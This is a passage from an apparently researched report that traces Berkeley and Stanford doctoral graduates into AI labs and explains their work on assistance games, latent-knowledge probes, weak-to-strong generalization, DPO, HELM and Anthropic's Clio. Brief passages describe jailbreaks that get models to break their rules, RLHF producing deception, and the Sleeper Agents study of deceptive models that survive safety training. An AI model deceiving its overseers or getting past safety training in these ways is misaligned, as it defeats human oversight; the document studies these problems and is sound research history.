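A practical reason for this is that assistance games are very hard to solve. The machine has to plan while considering every goal the person might have, and it needs a realistic model of how people behave. Laidlaw and colleagues built a version in the video game Minecraft in which an assistant helps a player build a house without seeing the plan. There are more than 10^400 possible houses, whereas earlier experiments had used fewer than 20 possible goals. Correctly placing or removing a block earns one point, and each mistake loses one.

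They first tried Schulman's PPO algorithm. The table shows their results with a simulated player on houses that the assistant had not seen in training.

| Assistant | Share of the house finished | Player's building actions | Share of the house built by the assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70.8 percent | 200 | None |
| PPO | 71.6 percent | 203 | 0 percent |
| PPO with the best adjustments | 74.1 percent | 191 | 7.2 percent |
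| AssistanceZero | 79.8 percent | 158 | 27.0 percent |

Early in training, an assistant that doesn't know the plan usually puts blocks in the wrong place and loses points. Assistants trained with PPO therefore learned to build almost nothing. In AssistanceZero, one part of the network predicts the rewards and the player's next moves, and a separate search procedure uses those predictions to choose an action. The CHAI researchers adapted the search from AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for chess and Go.

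The assistant also reduced the work of real players, who rated it nearly as helpful as an expert human. In one game it built the walls too high. When the player broke one block, the assistant worked out the right height and removed the other extra blocks. The 2016 theory predicts this behavior from a machine that treats a correction as information.

Laidlaw and colleagues suggest training language models in the same way. For a programming assistant, θ could be a set of tests that the finished code should pass. But it is much harder to simulate a user who asks for software, changes her mind and explains herself badly than to simulate a Minecraft player. An assistant trained with a poor simulation could misread real people.

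CHAI's students also had many other research subjects to take to their later jobs. Russell's 2023 report lists assistance games as one of five research areas, alongside recommender systems, robustness against attacks, cooperation among several agents, and social impacts. In one project, a team including Gleave and Dennis beat superhuman Go programs with a simple strategy that wouldn't fool a human player.

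Toyer, Emmons and Watkins worked together at CHAI on a benchmark for jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a language model to break its rules. All three later joined OpenAI or Google DeepMind. Emmons also helped show how RLHF can lead to deception when an AI system sees more than the person judging it. Work like this needs no new training method and deals with systems the labs already sell, so it was much easier to take to a lab than the theory on which Russell founded the center.

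## Students of Berkeley's robustness and statistics groups, 2018 to 2026

The jailbreaks that Toyer, Emmons and Watkins studied at CHAI are part of an older subject, robustness, which several other Berkeley groups had worked on for years. Robustness researchers test whether a model still behaves well on inputs that are unlike its training data or were chosen to mislead it.

In *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) tested UnifiedQA, a question-answering model, on a collection of two-choice questions. Its accuracy fell from 80.4 to 70.9 percent when they put some wrongly answered questions before each one. Correctly answered questions lowered it by about as much, so the drop may have come from the unfamiliar extra text rather than from the model copying wrong answers. Most of the other models tested were largely unaffected.

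Until about 2020, most robustness research dealt with image classifiers, where a failure was a wrong label and everyone agreed on the right one. Language models changed this. People can type anything into a chatbot, so no training set covers all the inputs. And when a hostile user gets a model to break rules that its developers tried to teach it, that is a failure of alignment as well as robustness. In *Jailbroken* (2023), Alexander Wei, Nika Haghtalab and Jacob Steinhardt found two reasons why safety training fails against jailbreaks. A model's training to be helpful can conflict with its training to be safe, and safety training covers a narrower range of text than the model can handle.

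Correct training labels also became harder to get. Robustness researchers had long studied what a model learns when some labels are wrong. With language models, the labels often come from human raters, who may approve a false answer because they can't check it, and this happens more often as models take on harder tasks.

### Five professors who shared students

Steinhardt, a co-author of "Concrete Problems in AI Safety", joined Berkeley's statistics department in 2019, after a Stanford doctorate under Percy Liang and time at OpenAI. He also belongs to the department of electrical engineering and computer sciences, so his students can come from either department. According to the Hertz Foundation's *Jacob Steinhardt, PhD*, his main goal is to make machine learning reliable and aligned with human values, which includes work on robustness, security and reward specification. He is also chief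 executive of Transluce, a nonprofit lab that builds public tools for understanding AI systems.

Dawn Song and David Wagner came from computer security, where researchers assume an opponent is looking for the weak point. Dan Klein works on natural language processing and did his doctorate at Stanford under Christopher Manning. Michael Jordan, who co-wrote the TRPO paper with Schulman and Abbeel, held posts in statistics and computer science.

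Eric Wallace had Klein and Song as advisers, Collin Burns had Klein and Steinhardt, and Dan Hendrycks had Song and Steinhardt. Adding up the professors' lists would count all three twice.

Hendrycks and Steinhardt wrote *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (2021) with Nicholas Carlini, a former student of Wagner's, and John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI. The paper treated robustness and alignment as parts of one field. Hendrycks, Carlini and Schulman earned their PhDs at Berkeley, and Steinhardt taught there.

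### Where the students went

| Student | Advisors | Post and date | Kind of work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nicholas Carlini | Wagner | Google Brain, 2018; Anthropic, 2025 | Security research, then safeguards |
| Dan Hendrycks | Song, Steinhardt | Center for AI Safety, 2022 | Safety, outside the three labs |
| Collin Burns | Klein, Steinhardt | OpenAI, 2023; Anthropic, 2024 | Safety at OpenAI; Anthropic team unconfirmed |
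| Eric Wallace | Klein, Song | OpenAI, 2023 | Safety and capabilities |
| Alexander Wei | Haghtalab, Jordan, Steinhardt | OpenAI, by 2025 | Capabilities |
| Erik Jones | Steinhardt | Anthropic, by 2025 | Team unconfirmed |
| Alexander Pan | Steinhardt | None confirmed; thesis in 2026 | Thesis on misalignment |

Five of the seven went to one of the three labs. These seven are among the groups' best-known students, so the share of all the groups' graduates who went to these labs is probably much lower.

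In 2017, Carlini and Wagner tested ten published methods for detecting images designed to fool a classifier and found that all ten could fail. Carlini finished his doctorate in 2018 and went on testing defenses at Google Brain and then Google DeepMind, work classified here as security research rather than safety-team work. By February 2026 he was on Anthropic's Safeguards team, which is classified as a safety team.

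Wallace's interests also stayed much the same when he moved to OpenAI. In 2023, USENIX's *Eric Wallace* described him as a student working on making language models robust, secure and private, who had studied how models memorize their training data. The Org's *Eric Wallace* dates his start at OpenAI to November 2023, while he was still working on his doctorate. He had finished it by March 2026, according to a University of Pennsylvania talk notice, *Eric Wallace (OpenAI)*. He co-leads the Alignment Training team, which works on safety, alignment and capabilities. A count based on team names would include him among safety staff, although an unknown share of the team's work is making models more capable.

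Wei is a clearer case of someone whose student papers would suggest the wrong team. *Jailbroken* is a safety paper, but at OpenAI he worked on reasoning. In July 2025 he announced that an experimental model had solved five of the six problems from that year's International Mathematical Olympiad, enough for a gold medal.

Jones was a computer science student working on the robustness of future systems, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Erik Jones*. His earlier Stanford degrees were a bachelor's and a master's, so he counts only toward Berkeley. The Singapore Conference on AI's *Erik JONES* (2025) lists him as a researcher at Anthropic that April. ML Anthology's *Steinhardt, Jacob* includes a paper from the same year that Jones wrote with Dragan and Steinhardt. They found that someone could do harm by combining models that are each safe alone, a danger that a lab would miss if it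 tested only its own model.

Hendrycks never joined a frontier lab's safety team. He was still writing for the Center for AI Safety in September 2026, when he and Hiscott covered a resignation at Anthropic in *Anthropic Researcher's Resignation Propels AI Risk into the Public Eye* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026). But the labs have used his work. *Collin Burns* lists two benchmarks that Burns published in 2021 with Hendrycks, Song, Steinhardt and others. Both measure capabilities rather than safety. MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions on many subjects, became a standard measure of language models, and MATH is a set of competition problems.

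Just five of the 48 people in Berkeley's 2026 list, *Ph.D. Dissertations*, had Steinhardt, Song, Wagner or Klein as an advisor. Of those five, only Pan has a title that mentions misalignment, *Understanding Misalignment in AI Agents*. Julien Piet, a student of Wagner's, wrote partly about detecting misuse of internet systems. Charlie Snell, a student of Klein's, wrote about moving computation from training to the time when a model answers, which is mainly a way to make models more capable. The advisor's name alone is therefore weak evidence of what a student worked on.

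### What a model knows but doesn't say

Burns worked on the same question during his doctorate and at two labs. In the second year of his doctorate he was working on making language models honest and interpretable, according to *Collin Burns on alignment research and discovering latent*, an introduction to an interview with him. A model can contain information that it leaves out of its answers. Steinhardt described a small example in Schmidt Sciences' *Community Perspective*, in which a model failed to say where he worked although its internal representation of UC Berkeley was active.

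In December 2021, Christiano and two colleagues had framed the extraction of such knowledge as a theoretical problem, in which a method must work even in the worst case. Burns, Ye, Klein and Steinhardt studied the problem experimentally, using existing models. They thanked Christiano for discussions, and Jared Kaplan of Anthropic for suggestions and resources early in the project, so people with ties to the labs were helping Burns before he worked at one.

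Their method, contrast-consistent search, uses no correct answers. It relies on the fact that a clear-cut statement and its negation can't both be true.

1. The software turns each question into two statements. "Are cats mammals?" becomes one version with the answer "Yes" and one with the answer "No".
2. The language model reads both, and the software records its internal activations for each.
3. The software subtracts the average of all the "Yes" activations from each "Yes" version, and does the same for "No". Otherwise the easiest difference to find would be the last word.
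4. A probe turns each set of activations into a probability that the statement is true. Training adjusts only the probe and leaves the language model alone.

Call the two probabilities p_yes and p_no. They should add up to 1, and the probe pays a penalty when they don't:

consistency loss = (p_yes − (1 − p_no))²

A probe could avoid this penalty by giving every statement a probability of 0.5. The researchers therefore added a second penalty, which is small only if the probe confidently rejects one of the statements:

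confidence loss = min(p_yes, p_no)²

Training reduces the sum of the two, averaged over all the questions. Here are some possible outputs for the question about cats.

| p_yes | p_no | Consistency loss | Confidence loss | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0.30 | 0.04 | 0.09 | 0.13 |
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.95 | 0.05 | 0 | 0.0025 | 0.0025 |
| 0.05 | 0.95 | 0 | 0.0025 | 0.0025 |

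To answer a question, the software averages p_yes and 1 − p_no. For the first row, the average is (0.90 + 0.70) / 2, or 0.80, so the answer is yes.

The last two rows have the same loss, though in one cats are mammals and in the other they aren't. The probe can therefore sort statements into two groups but can't identify which group is true. For their main results, Burns and his co-authors scored each test both ways and kept the better score, which slightly favors the method. They also described a way to identify the true group without labels.

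The probe averaged 71.2 percent accuracy across ten sets of questions and five models, compared with 67.2 percent for asking the models directly. A probe trained on correct answers reached 83.7 percent, so the models' activations could support much higher accuracy than this probe achieved. Its best result was on UnifiedQA with the misleading introduction, where the accuracy of direct answers fell by 9.5 points while the probe's rose from 82.1 to 83.8 percent.

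The researchers hadn't tested a model that was actively lying. A deeper problem was that truth isn't the only thing that flips when a statement is negated. If Alice believes that cats are mammals, she also disbelieves the opposite, so a probe that tracked Alice's opinions would get the same low loss. A Google DeepMind team that included Farquhar and Shah raised this objection in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (2023). They proved that arbitrary features can satisfy the method's consistency test, and their experiments produced probes that predicted some other prominent feature of the text. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) similarly argues that once the software has removed the difference between "Yes" and "No", the most prominent feature left may not be knowledge.

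The 2022 paper is stronger evidence that models contain usable information about truth than that its method reliably finds it. Berkeley researchers continued to work on the question. ML Anthology's page *Feng, Jiahai* lists a 2025 paper with Russell and Steinhardt on probes that extract simple statements about the world from a model's activations. In several tests where the model's output was unfaithful to its input, the extracted statements remained accurate. Feng has no confirmed job at a frontier lab.

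### From Berkeley to Superalignment

By December 2023 Burns was on the part of OpenAI's Superalignment team that studied generalization. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov and colleagues, 2023) begins with a similar worry. If a model writes a million lines of complicated code, people can't reliably judge whether it is safe, so RLHF may stop working.

Nobody had a superhuman model to practice on, so the team used a small language model in place of the human supervisor and a large one in place of the superhuman student. They trained the small model on correct answers and had it label new examples. They then trained the large model on those labels, mistakes included. For comparison, they also trained a copy of the large model on correct answers, which gave a ceiling. The measure of success is the performance gap recovered, or PGR:

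PGR = (student − supervisor) / (ceiling − supervisor)

Suppose the supervisor scores 60 percent and the ceiling is 90 percent. A student that scores 75 percent recovers half of the gap, so its PGR is 0.5. A student that only copies the supervisor also scores 60 percent, so its PGR is 0.

The student models nearly always did better than the weaker models that supervised them, which is surprising, since the training rewarded them for copying. When a model at about the level of GPT-2 supervised GPT-4 on language tasks, GPT-4 typically recovered about half of the performance gap between the two. The team's explanation is that a large model has already learned a good deal about the task in pretraining, so the weaker model's labels only have to bring out what it learned.

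The results were worse on the other two tasks. On chess puzzles, students with the smallest supervisors recovered almost nothing. When predicting which ChatGPT answers people prefer, they usually recovered about 10 percent and almost never more than 20. That task is the closest of the three to real alignment training, and the team concluded that ordinary RLHF will probably scale poorly to superhuman models.

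Simple changes helped on some tasks. For language, the researchers added a term to the loss that strengthens the student's confidence in its own predictions, even where they differ from the supervisor's labels. With the smallest supervisor and the largest student, this raised the typical PGR from about 25 percent to nearly 80. In the example above, the student's score would rise from 67.5 to about 84 percent. This resembles the confidence loss of 2022, as both methods rely on the model having firm predictions of its own. Training models of increasing size in turn, with each one labeling examples for the next, helped on chess but not on the preference task.

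The student models also learned some of their supervisors' mistakes. When a student was much larger than its supervisor, its accuracy often rose and then fell before it had finished one pass through the data. With unlimited data, a student should end up copying its supervisor perfectly. However, larger students copied fewer mistakes than smaller ones, which is somewhat encouraging if the aim is to supervise very large models.

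The paper draws on robustness research, treating weak labels as a kind of noisy, biased data and citing earlier work by Hendrycks and others on training with wrong labels. But the standard methods for correcting such data mostly assume that researchers know what the bias is, and in this case they don't. Existing robust fine-tuning methods also gave no strong results in early trials.

The team acknowledged weaknesses in the analogy. GPT-4's training data included a huge amount of human writing, so it already contained human-level work on these tasks. Knowledge beyond what people have written down could be harder to bring out. A future model will also probably be very good at predicting what people think, so it would copy human errors more easily than models in 2023 could copy a small model's errors.

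### Later work on weak supervision

Later theory is consistent with much of this. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) proves upper and lower bounds on the student's errors and finds that the main limits come from the supervisor and the training objective. The supervisor has to generalize well and its confidence has to match its accuracy, and the student shouldn't train for too long on the supervisor's labels. For tasks with numerical answers, the student provably beats its supervisor by at least the amount they disagree, under certain assumptions.

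*Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) trains a classifier to predict which questions the strong model can already answer, and uses the model's own answers to those questions instead of the supervisor's.

Burns moved to Anthropic in December 2024 and went further in the same direction. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025), listed in the bibliography *Collin Burns*, describes a method that uses no supervisor. It searches for labels that don't contradict each other and that the model can easily predict from one another, then trains the model on them. On three tasks this worked about as well as training on correct labels. The method is a stronger version of the 2022 idea of searching for consistency, but it keeps much of the old weakness, since it can't bring out a concept that isn't already prominent in the model.

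His next listed paper, *Chunky Post-Training* (2026), is about data that teaches models habits their developers didn't intend. It reports such habits in leading models from several companies, which suggests that models still learn the wrong lessons from training data, an old problem in robustness research.

In April 2026 the US government chose Burns to run the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, where Christiano is an adviser, and then replaced him with Chris Fall. Accounts of the reason differ. A Commerce Department official told Mitchell (2026, *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher to Direct Federal*) that the department had decided to go in a different direction while it was still hiring Burns. MeriTalk's *Trump Administration Taps Chris Fall to Lead CAISI* repeats a Washington Post report that officials removed him after the White House realized he had worked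 for Anthropic.

### What the statistics department contributed

Jones, Wallace, Wei, Carlini and Hendrycks all earned their doctorates in computer science, and none of the students in the table is known to have a statistics degree from Berkeley. Because Steinhardt holds a position in the statistics department, it is easy to mistake people who never studied there for its graduates.

Two of the department's own doctoral students, Ruiqi Zhang and Licong Lin, worked with professors Peter Bartlett and Song Mei on the theory of machine learning. Some of that work bears on safety. Their paper with Mei and Yu Bai, *Negative Preference Optimization* (2024), presents a method for making a trained model behave as if it had never seen certain data. The simplest method, running training in reverse on the unwanted data, soon ruins the whole model. Their method adapts direct preference optimization, treating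 the unwanted answers as ones that people rejected. In tests, it could make a model forget half of a set of training data with reasonable results, whereas earlier methods had trouble with a tenth.

Neither student is known to have joined a safety team. Zhang writes in *Ruiqi Zhang* that he was to start as a quantitative researcher at the trading firm Citadel Securities in April 2026. Lin describes himself as a fifth-year student whose interests include mathematically motivated algorithms for alignment. Two people are too few to estimate what share of graduates join safety teams, but Zhang's choice is an example of finance competing with the labs for statisticians. On the evidence so far, the department contributed theory and a professor whose computer science students went to the labs. None of the department's own students is confirmed as safety staff, though Burns would count toward its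 total if students were grouped by their advisor's department.

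## Stanford doctorates in evaluation and alignment work, 2019 to 2026

The Stanford alumni who went into evaluation and alignment had mostly studied language processing, machine learning, robotics or cognitive science. None of them is known to have trained at a center like CHAI. Stanford has a Center for AI Safety, but none of the people below has a confirmed link to it.

Safety was also a small subject across the Stanford AI Lab. Of the lab's eleven job-seeking students, only Kyle Hsu mentioned it. Hsu went to Tesla, according to Stanford IRIS Lab's *Lab Members*. In July 2026 the Stanford AI Lab listed 49 papers its members were presenting at the International Conference on Machine Learning. Three had safety among their keywords, and eight had a benchmark in the title. Keywords are a rough measure, since one paper on reward hacking didn't use the word safety.

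### The alumni by advisor

| Person | Stanford training and advisors | Lab and date | Safety team? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sam Bowman | Doctorate, 2016; Potts, Manning | Anthropic, by 2024 | Yes |
| Long Ouyang | Doctorate and postdoc; Goodman | OpenAI, by 2022 | Yes |
| Alex Tamkin | Doctorate; Goodman | Anthropic, by 2024 | Borderline |
| Esin Durmus | Postdoc, 2020 to 2022; Jurafsky, Hashimoto | Anthropic, by 2024 | Borderline |
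| Jesse Mu | Doctorate, 2023; Goodman | Anthropic, by 2024 | Unconfirmed |
| Fereshte Khani | Doctorate, 2021; Liang | OpenAI, 2023 | Unconfirmed |
| Eric Mitchell | Doctorate; Finn | OpenAI, undated | Unconfirmed |
| Archit Sharma | Doctorate; Finn | Google DeepMind, undated | Unconfirmed |
| Mitchell Gordon | Doctorate; advisor unconfirmed | OpenAI, undated | Unconfirmed |
| Ananya Kumar | Doctorate; Liang, Ma | OpenAI, by 2024 | No |
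| Sang Michael Xie | Doctorate; Liang | OpenAI, undated | No |

Ten of the eleven have Stanford doctorates and two were postdocs there, with Ouyang in both groups. Only two were definitely on a safety team. The list overrepresents people whose research suggested a connection with safety, so the share on safety teams is probably lower among all Stanford graduates at the labs.

**Christopher Manning and Christopher Potts.** Samuel Bowman wrote his thesis on early neural network models for text. He became a professor at New York University, where he led an alignment research group from 2022 to 2024, and is now on long-term leave to work on safety at Anthropic, according to Foresight Institute's *Samuel Bowman*. A page by the research organization FAR AI, also titled *Samuel Bowman*, gives his title as alignment research lead. He began leading the NYU group six years after his doctorate, so Stanford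 seems to have taught him language processing rather than alignment. Potts's *Group* lists 16 Stanford doctorates for which he was the main advisor. Bowman is the only one of those graduates with a confirmed job on a lab's safety team.

**Percy Liang**, who also advised Steinhardt, earned his doctorate at Berkeley in 2011. Fereshte Khani studied fairness under him, including how noise in data can lead a model to discriminate. She spent two years at Microsoft before joining OpenAI in November 2023, according to her page on The Org. On her site, she describes alignment research in which many people adjust the same model without undoing each other's changes, but she doesn't name her team.

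Two other students of Liang's, Kumar and Xie, worked on robustness and then went into capabilities research. Kumar showed that fine-tuning can damage what a model learned in pretraining and make it perform worse on unfamiliar data. At OpenAI he worked on the reinforcement learning behind o1, the company's first reasoning model, and he later moved to Meta. Xie works at OpenAI on synthetic data and reinforcement learning.

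**Noah Goodman's** lab, CoCoLab, studies how people reason and use language, and it trains psychologists and computer scientists. The lab lists Ouyang as a former graduate student and postdoc. He was first author on the InstructGPT paper, which came from OpenAI's alignment team, so he probably had more influence on how companies train chatbots than anyone else in the table.

Mu studied how to train and interpret models using explanations in ordinary language. The computer science bibliography dblp lists him as an author of *Sleeper Agents* (2024), in which Anthropic researchers trained models to be deceptive and found that the deception could survive safety training. His coauthors include Bowman, Christiano and Kaplan. Mu is probably on a safety team, but papers alone aren't enough to confirm it.

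Tamkin's current job is uncertain. Goodman's lab lists Tamkin as an assistant professor at UC San Diego, but his own site still listed him at Anthropic in late 2025.

Four of Chelsea Finn's 14 former doctoral students (29 percent) were at OpenAI or Google DeepMind, close to CHAI's 27 percent. A fifth was at Google. The lab's page doesn't list any of them on a safety team. Eric Mitchell had an earlier interest in safety and had worked at Samsung on controlling household robots safely, according to Knight-Hennessy Scholars' *Eric Mitchell*, a profile from his time as a student.

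Professors Tatsunori Hashimoto and Dan Jurafsky jointly supervised Durmus as a postdoc. Stanford University's *dan's lab* lists 15 of Jurafsky's students who finished doctorates from 2020 to 2025. One, Urvashi Khandelwal, was at a frontier lab, Google DeepMind, and six had become professors or were about to. Finn's students, also at Stanford, joined the labs about four times as often.

None of **Surya Ganguli**'s students is confirmed on a safety team. Deep Ganguli, who started and leads Anthropic's Societal Impacts team, is a different person. Deep Ganguli was research director of Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI, which is a staff job. His website lists a doctorate from New York University and a bachelor's degree from Berkeley, so he counts toward neither Stanford nor Berkeley. This resolves one of the two open cases on Anthropic's first alignment paper.

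The table leaves out Shibani Santurkar and Dimitris Tsipras, two possible former postdocs, because neither their Stanford posts nor their later teams are confirmed.

### How direct preference optimization drops the reward model

Finn came from the same Berkeley group as Schulman, and in 2023 she and her Stanford colleagues published *Direct Preference Optimization*, a replacement for his PPO algorithm in RLHF. The method keeps the goal of RLHF but reaches it in one stage instead of two. Rafael Rafailov, Archit Sharma and Eric Mitchell were the lead authors, and Finn, Manning and Stefano Ermon were the senior authors.

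That goal is a high reward, minus the penalty for drifting away from the original model. If the reward r(x, y) for every answer y to a prompt x were known, the best possible trade-off would have an exact formula:

π*(y|x) = π_original(y|x) × exp(r(x, y) / β) / Z(x)

The best model starts with the original probabilities and increases those of answers with a high reward. A small β allows large changes. Z(x) is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Computing it requires a sum over every answer the model could write, so the formula isn't much use for training as it stands.

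Rafailov and his co-authors turned the formula around to give the reward in terms of the model:

r(x, y) = β log(π*(y|x) / π_original(y|x)) + β log Z(x)

The Bradley-Terry model uses only the difference between two rewards, and two answers to the same prompt have the same Z(x), so it cancels. What remains is a prediction of people's choices that needs only the language model and a frozen copy of the original. For an answer A that a person preferred to B, the loss is

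loss = −log σ(β log(π(A) / π_original(A)) − β log(π(B) / π_original(B)))

where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^−z) turns the difference in reward into a probability. Training lowers this loss by adjusting the language model itself. There is no separate reward model to train.

Suppose a prompt has only two possible answers, A and B, the original model gives each a 50 percent chance, and β is 0.5. If A's true reward is 1 and B's is 0, the exact formula gives A a probability of e² / (e² + 1), or 88 percent. The table shows the reverse calculation, from the model's probabilities to the rewards they imply.

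| Probability of A | Probability of B | Implied reward of A minus B | Predicted chance that a person prefers A | Loss if the person chose A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | 0.60 | −0.20 | 45 percent | 0.80 |
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 | 50 percent | 0.69 |
| 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 55 percent | 0.60 |
| 0.88 | 0.12 | 1.00 | 73 percent | 0.31 |

The last row recovers the true difference of 1, and training would settle there if people chose A 73 percent of the time. But if every recorded comparison favored A, the loss would keep falling as A's probability approached 100 percent, and the penalty for drifting would do little to keep the probability from rising.

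Each comparison also has a weight, which is larger when the model ranks the two answers wrongly. The weight is 0.55 in the first row and 0.27 in the last. When the researchers tried leaving out the weights, the model could degenerate.

### How well it worked

The experiments used models of up to 6 billion parameters. In one, the models summarized Reddit posts, and GPT-4 compared the summaries with ones people had written. GPT-4 chose the new method's summaries over the human ones about 61 percent of the time, and PPO's about 57 percent. The gap was wider on news articles, which neither model had trained on, where the rates were 36 percent and 26 percent.

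To check GPT-4's judgments, the researchers also had human raters compare the new method directly with PPO, and they asked GPT-4 to make the same comparison using two versions of the question.

| Judge | Share preferring the new method to PPO |
|---|---|
| GPT-4, asked which summary is better | 47 percent |
| GPT-4, also asked which is more concise | 54 percent |
| People | 58 percent |

The new method loses when GPT-4 is asked the first question and wins when it is asked the second. The team used the second for its main summarization results because the first led GPT-4 to favor longer and more repetitive summaries than people did. This is a good reason, although the choice also helped the team's own method. GPT-4 agreed with people about as often as people agreed with each other.

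The practical advantage of direct preference optimization over PPO is clearer than the difference in quality. It holds two networks instead of four and generates no text during training, so a university group can run it. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) describes it as much simpler to implement and more stable to train.

The drawback of this simplicity is that the model normally learns from a fixed set of comparisons, without the continuing feedback that Christiano and his co-authors had found necessary in 2017. The Stanford paper left open how far its method suffers from over-optimization, in which a model keeps improving on its training objective while its answers get worse.

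Of the three lead authors, Mitchell went to OpenAI, Sharma to Google DeepMind, and Rafailov, like Schulman, to Thinking Machines. The method can make a model more harmless or more useful, depending on which answers people prefer, so inventing it doesn't show that someone works on safety.

### Evaluation work and Stanford's benchmarks

Checking whether GPT-4 judges summaries fairly is typical evaluation work. An evaluation researcher at a lab decides which ability or behavior to measure, writes the tasks, runs the model and scores its answers. The researcher then decides whether the result is reliable enough to influence a release.

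An evaluation can go wrong if, for example, the model has seen the questions in training or the grader rewards the wrong thing. Small tests are also noisy. A model that would get 60 percent right in the long run can easily score anywhere from 50 to 70 on a test of 100 questions. A model that fails a test for dangerous abilities may only have needed a better prompt.

Stanford students got a lot of practice evaluating models. Percy Liang directs the university's Center for Research on Foundation Models, and Stanford HAI's page *Percy Liang* lists rigorous benchmarking among his main interests. The center's best-known benchmark, *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (2022), or HELM, tested 30 models under the same conditions and scored them on accuracy and on other qualities, such as bias, toxicity and whether a model's confidence matched how often it was right. Until then, developers had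 tested a typical model on only about 18 percent of HELM's main tests, which made models hard to compare. HELM raised that to 96 percent.

HELM had about 50 authors, including Durmus, Kumar and Xie. They had to choose tests, write prompts that were fair to models from different companies, and explain results that changed with the prompts' wording. A lab's evaluation staff do the same work. But Kumar and Xie went on to make models more capable, and a benchmark that finds a model's weaknesses is just as useful to people who want to build and sell a stronger one.

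Benchmark research has since moved on to agents. Liang's Stanford paper list includes a 2025 guide to building rigorous tests for them, which he wrote with Steinhardt and many others. Gordon, an assistant professor at MIT and a member of OpenAI's technical staff, is the only person in the table who says he designs evaluations for AI alignment and safety.

### Clio, a tool for studying real use

Benchmarks can find only the problems that somebody thought to test for. To find others, a company can study how people use its model, but the data are millions of private conversations. *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) describes how Anthropic does this without having staff read the conversations. Tamkin, who led the project, is one of at least three Stanford alumni among the 21 authors, along with Durmus and Kaplan, a former Stanford physics postdoc.

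Clio works in five steps:

1. A language model reads each conversation and writes down a few attributes, such as the topic or the task. Software adds simple ones, such as the number of turns.
2. Another model turns each description into an embedding, a list of numbers arranged so that texts with similar meanings are close together. An algorithm called k-means then sorts the embeddings into clusters. It places a number of center points, assigns each text to the nearest one, moves each center to the middle of its texts, and repeats.
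3. A language model reads samples from each cluster and writes a title and summary.
4. The software groups thousands of small clusters into broader ones, so that "write a dark comedy" might come under "writing assistance".
5. Analysts explore the result on a map, which they can color by language or by how often Claude refused.

Four filters protect privacy. The first model leaves private details out of its descriptions, and the software discards clusters with too few conversations or accounts. The model that writes the cluster summaries also omits private details, and a final model removes any cluster that still contains them. Private details include anything that could identify a small group, such as a village of 100 people.

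In 2024, Anthropic tested these filters on 5,000 conversations and found no private information in the final clusters, but the filters don't mathematically guarantee privacy. *CLIOPATRA* (2026) has since examined how to extract private information from summaries like these, so the earlier test may not be enough to show that the filters would stop someone trying to break the system.

To check Clio's accuracy, the team generated 19,476 artificial conversations on topics chosen in advance. Clio put 94 percent of them in the right category, compared with 5 percent for random guessing. A run on 100,000 conversations cost $48.81, or about a twentieth of a cent each.

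In a million real conversations, the largest category was web and mobile app development, at over 10 percent. Writing, research and education each made up between 6 and 10 percent. Other clusters would have been hard to guess, such as people asking Claude to run their tabletop role-playing games.

### Clio in safety work

When Anthropic uses Clio to look for abuse, it drops the minimum cluster size and the final privacy check. It can then trace results back to individual accounts, though only a small number of authorized staff can see them. The claim that Clio protects privacy therefore applies much more to its published statistics than to its safety work.

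In one case, Clio found many accounts asking for search engine keywords on the same topic. They were part of a network of automated accounts, which Anthropic removed. A filter that checks one conversation at a time would have missed the network, because no single conversation broke the rules.

Tamkin and colleagues also used Clio to find mistakes in Anthropic's safety classifiers. A version of Claude scored how worrying each conversation was, and the team compared each cluster's average score with how often the classifiers had flagged its conversations. The two measures mostly agreed, with a correlation of 0.71. Where they differed, the classifiers had flagged harmless requests for help with résumés and the combat statistics of Dungeons & Dragons characters, and had often missed translations of sexually explicit text. But this comparison treats Claude's scores as correct, so a mistake that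 Claude and the classifiers share would go unnoticed.

Clio is also poor at finding rare events. It looks for patterns across many conversations, so it would probably miss one person using Claude to plan something catastrophic, which is the kind of misuse safety teams worry about most.

This makes it hard to classify Tamkin and Durmus, whose work was partly safety work, whatever their team was called. Clio has helped Anthropic enforce its rules and improve its safeguards, but Tamkin's other projects include an index of AI's economic effects and Artifacts, a Claude feature for working on documents and code.

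### Statistics doctorates

Very little evidence connects Stanford's statistics department to the three labs' safety teams, and none of its graduates is confirmed on one. Stanford Statistics' *Alumni* lists each graduate's dissertation, advisor and committee but not their employer. Recent theses cover subjects such as time series, hypothesis testing and sampling methods, which are not closely related to alignment.

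The department's professors do work on language models, though. Emmanuel Candès co-wrote one of the AI lab's 2026 conference papers, on automating AI research, and David Donoho co-wrote two workshop papers on the effects of duplicates in training data. Their students could bring useful experience to a lab.

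## Internships, residencies, fellowships and professors on leave

A student with useful experience still has to get a lab's attention. In 2016 that usually happened through an advisor, a co-author or a summer job. In 2026 people with no connection to a lab can apply to programs directly, and several of those programs don't require a doctorate.

### Summer internships

An internship lets a lab watch a student work for a few months before deciding whether to offer a job. Many of the early Berkeley students at OpenAI, including Duan, Chen, Ho and Christiano, started as interns.

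Achiam is the clearest example of a Berkeley intern who went on to safety work. In July 2018, about a year after his internship began, he published *Variational Option Discovery Algorithms* with three co-authors, including Abbeel and Dario Amodei.

The paper describes a way to teach a simulated robot a range of skills without rewarding it for any task. The program picks a random number and gives it to the policy, which moves the robot. A second network predicts the number from the whole movement. Training rewards correct predictions, so the policy learns to move the robot in a recognizably different way for each number. The researchers started with a few numbers and added more as the predictions improved.

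All of this work is the kind of reinforcement learning Achiam already did at Berkeley, not safety research. Through it, people at OpenAI worked with him for a year before he had a leadership role.

Internships suit local students because a Berkeley student can keep going to an office in San Francisco after term starts, while a student from Michigan has to go home. But one well-documented career isn't enough to tell how often a summer internship leads to a job, and the labs don't routinely publish that rate.

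### Joint papers and apprenticeships

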